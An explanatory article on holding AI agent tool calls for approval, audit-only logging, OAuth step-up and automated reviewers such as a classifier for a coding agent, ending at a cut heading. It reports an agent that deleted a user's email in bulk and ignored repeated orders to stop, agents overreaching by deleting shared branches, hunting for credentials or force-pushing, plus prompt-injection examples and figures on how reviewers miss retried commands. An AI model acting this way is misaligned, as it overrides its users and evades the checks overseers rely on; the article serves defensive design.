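# Step-up approval and audit-only modes for AI agent tool calls

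## How a tool call is allowed, refused, held for approval or only logged

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and using software tools over several steps. To use a tool, it issues a tool call, which is a request to run one named tool with given arguments, such as refunding a particular customer a particular amount. Because the model chooses the tool and the arguments, the people who run the agent do not know beforehand exactly which calls it will make. Many of them therefore place a policy check between the agent and its tools. The check can let a call run, refuse it, or hold it until something more arrives, usually an approval. Holding a call this way is called step-up. The check can also run in audit-only mode, where it logs a verdict on every call but lets the call run regardless.

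For example, an agent might work on behalf of an employee at an online shop's support desk, reading customers' messages, looking up orders and paying refunds. The shop's one refund rule is that anything above $500 waits for approval. The agent calls the refund tool twice, first for $50 and then for $50,000. The amount alone doesn't show whether the larger refund comes from a misplaced decimal point, a customer's message written to mislead the model, or a proper request from a wholesale buyer.

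### The path of a call

The most widely used common format for these requests is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. To call a tool, a client on the agent's side sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. At its release of 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at over 400 million, a fourfold rise within the year. Downloads measure use only loosely, but these figures make it likely that a refund tool built today uses MCP.

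Tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them without a person choosing each one. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show confirmation prompts. It doesn't prescribe an interface for either, so each product builds its own.

The policy engine is software outside the model that compares a tool call with rules and returns a verdict. The enforcement point, usually a gateway between the agent and its tools, carries out the verdict. This division is older than AI agents. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardised the messages between the two components under their traditional names, policy decision point and policy enforcement point.

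Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such a pair. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers store their rules in a policy engine and attach it to a gateway, which intercepts each request and evaluates it before the tool runs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the checks run outside the agent's own code partly to reduce the risk that someone manipulates the agent into bypassing the rules. A cleverly worded complaint may persuade a model to ignore an instruction in its prompt, but it cannot change a comparison between 50,000 and 500 that runs on another machine. The gateway checks only the requests that pass through it, so if the agent also has a command line and a stored password for the payment system, it can make a refund that is never checked against the rule.

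The engine also needs the right facts. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a draft standard, maps an MCP tool and its arguments onto the four things an engine works with: who is acting, what the action is, what it acts on, and the surrounding context. Since the July 2026 release, MCP requests over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise calls without opening the message body. However, the refund amount is in the body, so a gateway that reads only the tool's name cannot tell a $50 refund from a $50,000 one. A server can have selected arguments copied into headers as well, but only text, true-or-false values and integers, so the shop would have to state its refunds in whole cents or dollars.

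Suppose the gateway does see the amounts. For the $50 refund, it sends the engine a description of the call. The engine compares $50 with $500 and returns "allow", and the gateway forwards the request. The refund server issues the refund, and the result goes back to the agent. Staff at the support desk notice at most a slight delay.

Refusal is nearly as simple. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives almost the same example in Cedar, the company's open-source rule language, in which only a user named John may process refunds, and only of $500 or less. The printed rule actually tests for an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500, an easy mistake to make when writing a limit. Under a rule like this, the engine returns "deny" for the $50,000 call, and the gateway does not forward it. The agent can tell the employee about the refusal or try something else.

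### Where the hold comes from

The AWS engine returns only those two verdicts, and the standard by Gazitt and colleagues has only "true" and "false". Neither has a "wait" verdict, so holding a call takes an extra mechanism, which builders have put in at least three different places.

A call can be held at the gateway. In the product that Frontegg's *Approval flows* documents, a matching rule pauses the call, the agent receives the status "pending approval", and the system notifies approvers by email or text message. An approver is the person or model that decides on a held call; here, approvers are people. The shop could require approval from a manager first and then from someone in finance, with a minimum number of approvals at each step. After the last approval the original call resumes automatically, and a rejection at any step denies it. An optional timer, off by default, approves requests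 that stay pending too long. Frontegg recommends it for low-risk flows where silence implies consent. If the shop turned it on for large refunds, the $50,000 would be paid even if no approver had seen the request.

Another place is the exchange between the gateway and the engine. A "false" verdict in the standard of Gazitt and colleagues can have further information attached, including instructions for step-up. McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, builds a full procedure on that opening, around what he names a "requestable denial". Applied to the shop, it runs like this:

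1. The gateway submits the $50,000 call for evaluation, and the engine returns "false" together with a notice that the shop can request approval, and a time by which it must do so. In the draft's own example that window is ten minutes.
2. The gateway submits an access request to an approval service and gets back a task handle, a reference number for the pending decision.
3. The approval service obtains a decision, from a person or an automated process, while the gateway polls for the result or waits for a callback.
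4. After a yes, the gateway sends the call to the policy engine again. Only a fresh "true" lets the refund run.

Under this draft, the engine evaluates the call again after an approval, with the approval as one more input. If the manager approves the refund at five o'clock but the fraud team froze the customer's account at half past four, a rule about frozen accounts still stops the payment. Frontegg's documented sequence, by contrast, resumes the call directly after the last approval. McGuinness also designed the task handle to outlast the process that received it, so an agent can stop at the denial and a new process can pick up the work hours or days later. The procedure is not yet a finished standard, but in June 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that its working group had adopted it as an official draft, along with the mapping for MCP tools.

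The tool's own server can also hold a call for approval. Since July 2026, an MCP server can respond to a call with a question, using the result type `input_required`. The client shows the question to the user, then repeats the original call with the answer included. Supabase, which hosts databases, told the Model Context Protocol project that it wants this feature so it can confirm with users before a query deletes data. The question goes to whoever is using the client, which at the shop is the support employee. If the shop offered the same agent to customers in a chat window, the customer would be asked to confirm their own $50,000 refund.

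### The same two calls in audit-only mode

Suppose the shop switches its check to audit-only mode. The engine makes the same comparison and reaches the same verdicts, so it records a hold for the $50,000 refund. The gateway forwards the call anyway, the refund server pays the $50,000, and the log records that enforcement would have held the refund. No approver gets a message, so the log doesn't show what an approver would have answered.

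AWS describes its version the same way, except that its engine cannot hold a call for approval. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the engine still computes a decision in this mode, but the gateway does not act on it. Customers can apply the setting to the whole engine or, in a related form, to a single rule. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a developer's test with a refund tool, in which the log contained a message that a $2,000 refund had gone through. Allowed and refused calls looked the same to the developer at first glance in the gateway's ordinary log. AWS reports the decisions through traces and metrics, so an operator who reads only that log may miss them.

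Audit-only mode shows how a rule would affect normal operations, but it provides no protection while it is on. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends using it before enforcement to avoid refusing calls unintentionally.

| Setting | $50 refund | $50,000 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement mode, rule refuses above $500 | Paid | Not paid; the agent receives an error |
| Enforcement mode, rule holds above $500 | Paid | Waits; paid if the approver agrees |
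| Audit-only mode, rule holds above $500 | Paid; log entry "allow" | Paid; log entry "would have held" |

### Step-up as wider permission

So far, "step-up" has meant that someone approves the refund. Much of the technical literature uses the term for something else, and which meaning applies determines what the shop knows by the time it pays the refund.

In MCP's own documents, step-up concerns permissions, which the protocol borrows from OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server issues the program an access token that carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. Support for OAuth is optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's machine and exchanges text directly with the client takes its credentials from the local environment instead, so the procedure below does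 not apply to it.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets a server decide which scopes a call needs based on its arguments. The shop's refund server could require `refunds:small` for refunds up to $500 and `refunds:large` for anything above that. If the agent's token has only `orders:read` and `refunds:small`, a refund above $500 would trigger the Step-Up Authorization Flow.

1. The client sends the $50,000 call with its token. The token is genuine and in date, so the server does not return status 401, the code for a missing or invalid token. It returns 403, "Forbidden".
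2. A header in the response names the error, `insufficient_scope`, and the scope that the call needs, `refunds:large`. It also points to a document with details of the server's authorization arrangements. The server should list every scope the operation requires at once, since asking for them one at a time would send the user through several rounds.
3. The client works out what to request by taking the union of the scopes it requested before and the scopes in the challenge:

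   {`orders:read`, `refunds:small`} ∪ {`refunds:large`} = {`orders:read`, `refunds:small`, `refunds:large`}

4. The client starts authorization again with the combined set. Typically a browser window opens, the employee consents, and the authorization server issues a new token.
5. The client repeats the original call with the new token. If the call keeps failing, the client should stop after a few attempts and treat the failure as permanent.

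Requesting the union of old and new scopes matters because servers may name only the scopes needed for the current operation. A client that requested only `refunds:large` could receive a token that no longer lets it read orders. The Model Context Protocol specification makes the client responsible for accumulating scopes. A client acting for a user should attempt the step-up flow, while one acting on its own behalf, with no user to consent, may give up.

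When the flow succeeds, the shop knows that its authorization server has authorized this client to make large refunds, but it has little evidence that the employee approved this particular $50,000 refund. The employee consented to a category of action. MCP leaves the design of the consent screen to the authorization server, and the screen need not show an amount. Because the scopes accumulate, the client can also make another $50,000 refund without getting a 403 while the new token remains valid.

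Finer scopes help only a little. The developer embesozzi points out in *Mastering secure APIs and AI agents with zero trust and fine-grained authorization* that a scope like `expenses:write` cannot distinguish approving a $100 expense from approving a $100,000 one. The shop's two scopes separate refunds at $500, but refunds of $501 and $50,000 still need the same token.

A more radical fix is to narrow the token itself. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. A working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor. The draft notes that an ordinary access token typically works for many transactions, which is more access than any one of them needs. An attacker who finds one in a log file could use it to start a new transaction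 for a larger amount. The draft proposes that services exchange the access token internally for a short-lived transaction token, valid for one transaction with its details fixed. A thief could not turn a $50 transaction token into a $50,000 one. But the fixed details describe the transaction under way, so if the agent mistakenly calls for $50,000 and nothing else intervenes, the shop gets a transaction token for $50,000.

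The problem is timing more than precision. The authorization server issued the token when the employee signed in at nine in the morning, but the customer's message didn't arrive until three, so the token cannot reflect a decision about this refund. Even when the 403 prompts a new token at three, the new consent is to the scope, which allows the agent to make such refunds but doesn't establish that anyone wants this one now.

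### Step-up as a fresh or stronger login

An older use of "step-up" concerns the login behind the token. The primary text for this use is the IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023). In its motivating example, which is similar to the shop's, an online store demands a stronger login when the price of a purchase exceeds a threshold. The store's own software estimates that threshold by a method the authorization server cannot see.

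The exchange resembles the scope flow but concerns how and when the user logged in. If the login behind a client's token was too weak or too long ago, the service returns status 401 with the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. In the response, `acr_values` lists acceptable classes of login in order of preference, and `max_age` gives the maximum number of seconds since the user last actively logged in; one example in the standard sets it to five. The client sends the user to the authorization server with the same requirements. The user logs in again, perhaps with a hardware key, and the new token records the class and time of that login. The client then repeats its request with the new token, and the service checks the record.

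Renewing a token does not change the recorded time of login, so an agent cannot make a stale login look fresh by refreshing its token. If the user cannot meet the requirement, the authorization server should report failure. Otherwise it might keep issuing tokens of a kind the service has already rejected, leaving the client in a loop.

Bertocci and Campbell call "step up" a metaphor because they don't assume a universal ranking of login methods. Stepping up means switching from a login method the service won't accept for a particular request to one it will accept.

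For the $50,000 refund, a successful login of this kind is good evidence that the right employee was present a moment ago, and it would stop someone who had stolen her session. It would not catch a misplaced decimal point, because the agent, the account and the employee are all genuine and only the refund is wrong. Neither `acr_values` nor `max_age` can specify an amount, and the employee may touch her security key simply because she saw a login prompt. The new token may also work for other calls until the login is too old again. With a five-minute limit, an agent could send a great many refunds after one touch of the key. An agent that runs overnight on its own account has no user who could log in again.

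### Step-up as approval of one action

In action approval, an approver says yes or no to one particular tool call, such as a $50,000 refund to a particular customer for a particular order. This is the only one of the three procedures in which the refund itself is judged. If the answer is yes, the shop knows that an approver it appointed accepted this refund after the agent proposed it. How much assurance that gives depends on what the approver saw and on whether the call that runs is the one they approved.

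Kasselman and colleagues state, however, that a confirmation click in the agent's interface is not authorization by itself, and that the agent must not treat it as sufficient. The refund server receives a message from a client, and a claim in that message that somebody clicked "yes" is only as reliable as the client. Their draft therefore turns the click into an event at the authorization server, for instance through a protocol that sends a notification to the user's phone. The answer then reaches the authorization server without passing through the agent. They acknowledge that this protocol fits awkwardly with confirmations in the middle of a task. They also call the whole process "step-up authorization", although the user approves or denies a requested operation.

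An approval also doesn't prove who gave it, because someone else could have used the approver's unlocked screen. Before paying a $50,000 refund, a careful shop could require a token with the scope for large refunds, approval of this refund, and a recent login by the manager who approves it. The manager's login would then matter more than that of the employee the agent works for.

| Meaning of step-up | What success establishes about the $50,000 refund | What it leaves open |
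|---|---|---|
| Wider permission | The agent may make refunds of this class | Whether anyone wants this refund; who is at the keyboard |
| Fresh or stronger login | The user logged in recently, by an accepted method | Whether the user knows of the refund or agrees to it |
| Action approval | An approver accepted this refund | Whether the agent has permission; who really answered |

Vendors have not settled on any of these usages. Frontegg's *Policies* lists three separate outcomes that administrators can choose for a matching rule: "Deny", "Step up" and "Request approval". "Step up" requires the user to supply additional authentication, such as a second login factor or an administrator's token, while "Request approval" sends the call to a human reviewer. Both come after the gateway has verified the user's identity and checked the user's role or permissions, so step-up in MCP's sense, meaning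 wider permission, belongs to a different stage. The shop's rule about refunds above $500 would be a "Request approval" rule in this product. An administrator who chose "Step up" because of the name would get an additional authentication check instead of a human review. From here on, "step-up" means action approval unless stated otherwise.

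## The case for asking a person before consequential actions

The argument for asking a person first starts from the fact that people can repair many of an agent's mistakes afterwards, but not all of them. If a shop's agent misstates the opening hours, someone can send a correction. But if it pays $50,000 to the wrong customer, the shop may never get the money back, so a check helps only if it comes before the payment.

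OpenAI reasoned this way about Operator, its early web-browsing agent. The *Operator System Card* sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they could be reversed. Even buying the wrong pair of shoes, which would merely annoy the user, called for a safeguard such as explicit confirmation. OpenAI has since retired both Operator and its successor, according to *ChatGPT agent*, but the current product keeps the rule. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that should ask before it does anything that is hard to undo or that commits the user financially or legally.

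The person also knows what the task was meant to achieve. An agent works from text, some of it written by strangers. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* therefore treats only the user's direct instructions as permission, and not web pages, emails or tool outputs, however urgent they sound. If a customer writes that the manager has already agreed to the $50,000, the agent can't tell whether that is true, but the manager can.

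People who bear the risk of an agent's mistakes also have a fair claim to be asked before it acts. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* makes users responsible for what the agent does, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". At the shop, the support employee has followed the conversation, but the shop loses the money if a refund is a mistake. That is a reason to send large refunds to a manager, along with whatever the employee knows.

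### Someone has to answer for it

If a model approves a fraudulent refund, the shop cannot discipline it as it would a manager. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico calls accountability the hard problem and asks, "can you prove a specific human approved a high-consequence action?" Yubico sells the kind of security key that the article recommends as proof, so the author has an interest in the answer. But AWS, which sells no such keys in this context, gives similar advice in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which tells operators to log who reviewed each action, when the request went out, when the answer came back and what it was.

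The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14, in the wording adopted in 2024, requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and can disregard or reverse an output or stop the system. This requirement is broader than approval of individual actions but also weaker, because a company could satisfy much of it with good monitoring and a stop button. The article comes closest to requiring such approval for remote biometric identification. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

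The EU AI Act's human oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* listed human oversight among the duties that the Commission proposed to postpone, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, made the postponement law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. An agent that pays refunds probably falls outside both lists, so the shop would be asking a manager for its own reasons, not because these duties require it.

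### What developers make their agents ask about

Developers agree that money and messages need special care, but disagree about what form it should take. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, the agent asks before making a purchase. Google's browser agent hands the final step of a payment to the user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* rules out purchases and permanent deletions altogether. This goes further than the argument for confirmation requires, because users cannot approve even a purchase they want.

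| Product or guide | Paying for something | Sending a message |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guide for developers | User confirms immediately before | User confirms immediately before |
| Gemini Spark | User confirms | User confirms |
| Gemini in Chrome | User takes over the final step | User confirms |
| Claude in Chrome | Prohibited | Depends on the permission mode the user chose |

Mistral's *Safety and approvals* casts the widest net: its agent stops before anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes in an outside system.

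OpenAI advises that an agent first do whatever work it safely can, then ask immediately before the risky step, explaining the action and the risk. Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, suggests that the agent fill in the whole form and stop before the click that submits it. Asking late is better because the person can then see the amount and the recipient on the screen. OpenAI makes an exception for sensitive data. It treats typing such data into a web form as sending it, so the agent must ask before it types.

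### The life of a held call

Software has to do four things to hold a call: stop the run, save its state, reach the approver and act on the answer. AWS describes a callback pattern that does this with Step Functions, its service for running multi-step workflows. For the $50,000 refund it would go as follows:

1. The workflow reaches the refund step, issues a task token and pauses. The token is a reference to this particular pause.
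2. The system saves what the approver will need, including the proposed refund, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences. AWS wants this in durable storage before any notification goes out.
3. The token travels to an approval application through a queue, an email or a web callback, and the application shows the manager the refund.
4. The manager answers. The application, which holds the necessary credentials, reports `SendTaskSuccess` or `SendTaskFailure` together with the token.
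5. Success resumes the workflow and the shop pays. Failure takes the workflow down its error path, where the developer should make sure that no payment happens.

The workflow service records where the run stopped, so the agent doesn't have to wait. An agent that does wait can lose its session. On AWS's hosting service for agents, a program that waits for an approver in the wrong place can block the health check, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes without a response. The manager might approve a refund after the run that requested it has ended.

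Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a function, `waitForApproval()`, that handles much the same sequence. In its example, an expense-claim workflow checks that the amount is above zero, reports that it is waiting, and stops for up to seven days. One method approves the waiting workflow and another rejects it with a reason. The wait can last for months without keeping an agent running, whereas Cloudflare expects a wait of minutes for a question from an MCP server.

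A simpler arrangement works when the end user is also the approver, and AWS recommends two options for this case. The first is a confirmation step that returns the function's name and arguments to the application, which asks the user for a yes or no. The second passes the whole call to the application, which can change the arguments or run further checks before deciding. Both would suit the support employee confirming a $50 refund better than a separate finance team.

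### When nobody answers

If the approver is asleep, on holiday or no longer with the company, a request with no time limit can stall the run indefinitely. AWS lists omitting the time limit as a common mistake. It recommends sending an expired request to a second reviewer or to management, or defaulting to a safe outcome, typically blocking the action. Cloudflare's sample code schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24, and checks that the request is still open before sending either.

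The action taken when an approval request times out matters more than the length of the wait. Frontegg's optional timer would pay the $50,000 if nobody responded in time. AWS's usual fallback would block the payment, which is clearly the better error for a refund, because the shop can still pay a wrongly blocked customer the next day but may not be able to recover money it paid by mistake. Blocking can also cause damage, such as when the held call would renew an expiring domain name or shut down a server that is leaking data, so the shop has to choose a fallback for each kind of action.

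A developer can accidentally build an approval step that treats silence as consent. Cloudflare's timeout-handling example raises an error if the wait for approval ends with an empty result. The basic example on the same page has the same seven-day limit but no such check. If an expired wait does return an empty result, as the timeout example assumes, a workflow copied from the basic example alone would pay the expense after a week without a response.

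Agents that run unattended make this an everyday problem. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer, and pauses when it needs confirmation. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* advertises an agent that works while its user sleeps and asks before it spends money or sends emails. But Google warns on its help page that users who are offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action, and advises against scheduling anything sensitive. The warning suggests that the agent can't be relied on to ask every time.

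A refund awaiting approval doesn't have to stop an agent's work for the night. OpenAI lets an agent group several imminent, well-defined actions into a single confirmation, as long as it leaves out later steps that are still unclear. The shop's agent could prepare thirty refunds overnight and present them to the manager at nine in the morning. A single click would then approve all thirty, though each is a separate decision.

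### Approving a whole class at once

Approvers who see the same request every day will want to approve it permanently. AWS calls this a persistent trust grant and accepts it for routine operations, but notes that the person then makes the judgment when granting trust instead of when the agent acts. Suppose the manager approves a $600 refund for a broken lamp and ticks "always allow refunds". A month later, the agent requests a $50,000 refund. Nobody reviews it because it matches the grant, even though the manager was thinking only of the lamp when granting it.

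AWS therefore wants each grant tied to a specific command, argument pattern or resource, with a record of it and a way to revoke it. High-risk operations should either be ineligible for these grants or need reconfirmation at set intervals. AWS advises against unlimited grants, which it says "effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations". A grant for refunds up to $600 on lamps from one faulty batch would meet AWS's standard.

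Consumer products also limit what a standing approval covers. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" option that appears on some approval cards, but not for members of managed workplaces or for actions that need additional safety review. In OpenAI's cloud browser, permission to visit a website doesn't count as approval of a payment there. Even on a site where the user has chosen to allow everything, Anthropic's browser agent asks before it downloads a file or grants an authorization.

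### The agent that was told to confirm

In February 2026 Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her Mac mini, to look through her email. She was director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), so she was better placed than most to know the risks. By her own account, she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

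The agent began deleting Yue's email in bulk. Her screenshot shows that she asked it at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and by 6:03 had told it twice more to stop. It carried on, at one point using a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

Yue says the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a shorter version so that the model can continue within its text limit. Yue believes her instruction was lost in this step. That doesn't explain everything, because the agent also ignored the orders to stop, which came after it had started deleting.

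Yue had asked for an approval step, but only in the conversation. Nothing outside the model enforced it, so the agent could delete email whether or not the model still had that instruction. If a gateway had held every delete command until Yue approved it, no email would have been deleted without approval, even if the model had lost the entire conversation. The gateway would have had to cover the command line, since that is how this agent reached the inbox.

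*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind, built at IBM. When the agent has written code for its next step, separate software scans the code for calls to sensitive tools and, if it finds one, pauses the run until a person confirms. In a demonstration, an attacker's request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the gate pauses the run. The benchmark results provide little evidence about the gate. The full policy system raised task success by 15 to 38 percentage points, but the paper attributes the gains to other parts, such as step-by-step instructions.

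Commercial products mix the two approaches. Google's description of its Chrome agent, quoted by 9to5Google, says that a fixed list of sensitive sites triggers one kind of confirmation and that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. OpenAI's and Google's guides both supply text that developers can paste into an agent's instructions to tell it when to ask for confirmation, a more careful version of what Yue did. Google also runs a separate safety system that can mark an action `require_confirmation`, but the developer's program has to ask the user. Google's sample function for this is a placeholder that prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE", so if a developer leaves it unchanged, the marked actions are approved without asking the user.

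### The objection that people stop reading

A working approval gate on Yue's inbox might have prompted her about hundreds of emails, one at a time or in large batches. She would probably have read the first few. Critics of human approval expect that she would have approved the rest by reflex, in which case her name in the log would show little more than that she had clicked.

Supporters of human approval know this, and AWS warns at the start of its guidance that "routing every agent action through human review produces rubber-stamp approvals". It proposes reserving human review for decisions where a person's judgment changes the outcome. Fixed rules should select those decisions, because a model that has read the same hostile message as the agent might rate a dangerous call as harmless. But even AWS's suggested baseline would require many reviews. Only read-only operations run without approval,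 and low-risk changes still need one reviewer, so a support desk that followed it would hold the $50 refunds for review too.

AWS also tells operators to check their approval records for signs of fatigue. An operator might find a manager who approved forty refunds in two minutes, but could not tell from the records how many she should have refused. To measure that, someone has to give approvers refunds already known to be bad and count how many they reject.

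## The case for an automated reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI both encountered reflexive approval with their coding agents, which run commands on a developer's computer and can ask for permission dozens of times a day. Both companies now favour handing most of these approvals to an automated reviewer, a model that checks tool calls before they run. People then see only the few calls that the reviewer blocks and the agent can't replace with something safer.

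*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for using an automated reviewer, starting with how people respond to frequent approval prompts. Some annoyed users switch to a mode with no checks. Others write a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`, which permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Still others keep approving commands they don't understand. A model can also review actions at any hour, so an agent can work through the night without waiting for its user.

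Developers optimise the agent to complete the task, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, so if it reviews its own calls, it may treat approval as an obstacle. Using a separate reviewer is more complex, but that reviewer only has to decide whether the call should run.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's coding agent is Claude Code, and the setting that gives it an automated reviewer is auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for a tool call:

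1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without review. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect them through version control, the software that records changes to a project.
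3. Everything else goes to a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier is a Claude model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is "block", the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

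The test is whether the user authorised the action, which is stricter than whether the action helps with the task. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, an agent ran into a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Both agents were trying to help. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch this kind of overreach and honest mistakes about how far an action's effects extend.

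### What the reviewer reads

Auto mode shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own account of what it is doing or the results that tools return.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents the agent from talking it into a bad decision. An agent can easily write that a deletion is safe "because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and a reviewer that read this might believe it. Hiding tool results protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a file, web page or message. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The reviewer never sees the file, but it does see a call that would send passwords to an address the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block the call.

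In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of overreaching actions when it also read the agent's text and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous calls but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

This design also leaves the reviewer with few facts to check a call against. If an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. At the shop, a reviewer built this way would receive the employee's request to settle a complaint, followed by a call to refund $50,000. A customer's false claim that the manager had agreed couldn't influence its decision, but without the order record, it couldn't detect that the customer had paid only $500.

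Anthropic has since let the classifier see some facts again, from sources other than the agent's own account. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code itself now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and shows the classifier what it finds. Developers can also attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read. The shop could use such a note to give the classifier the order total whenever the agent looks up an order.

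When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of a user's message, so anything in it would look authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task at the handover, while the real user's words are still available for comparison, and reviews the work again when the second agent reports back.

### After a block

When auto mode blocks a call, it doesn't wait for an approver. It gives the agent a reason for the refusal and tells it to look for a safer path instead of working around the block. In most sessions, the reason Anthropic now gives is only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to step-up approval, asking the user.

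This fallback requires a user who can answer. At launch, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This lets a long job continue after a few mistaken blocks, but it weakens what Anthropic had described as the backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

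### The launch figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data where it shouldn't go. The first set measures the false positive rate, the share of harmless calls that the classifier blocks. The other two measure how many harmful calls it misses.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data leaks missed |
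|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the wrongful blocks but lets more harmful calls through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so overreach that nobody noticed isn't in the set.

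In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something as consent that wasn't. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushed, which overwrites the shared history of the work. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

The 0.4% looks negligible until it applies to a long task. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 100 harmless calls that reach the reviewer is

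1 − (1 − 0.004)^100 ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. Over 500 calls it is about 87%. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, an agent would run into eight or nine wrongful blocks in every 100 calls, which is why the second stage is worth its cost.

In practice, errors probably cluster. If a company hasn't told auto mode about its own file store, the classifier may repeatedly block the same harmless upload, while another company sees no blocks at all. The odds of three independent errors on three given calls are roughly one in 16 million, so a harmless session that reaches the three-block limit has almost certainly done so because the classifier lacks some fact. Anthropic's documentation attributes most repeated blocks to the same cause.

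After one wrongful block, the agent usually has to retry only once. But if wrongful blocks keep happening, frustrated users may disable a guardrail or grant the agent wider permissions, according to *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026). Automated review was supposed to end these habits, so repeated wrongful blocks can defeat its purpose.

The same arithmetic applies to customers' reports. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4% per call, wrongful blocks alone would affect about 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 reviewed calls. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence without a count of how many blocks were correct.

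Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a miss. Suppose an agent tries three versions of an overreaching command, and each has an independent 17% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes before a third block brings in the user is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure should be lower, because a classifier that refused the first version would probably refuse a close variant, but the three-block limit is still less strict than it sounds.

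### From preview to default

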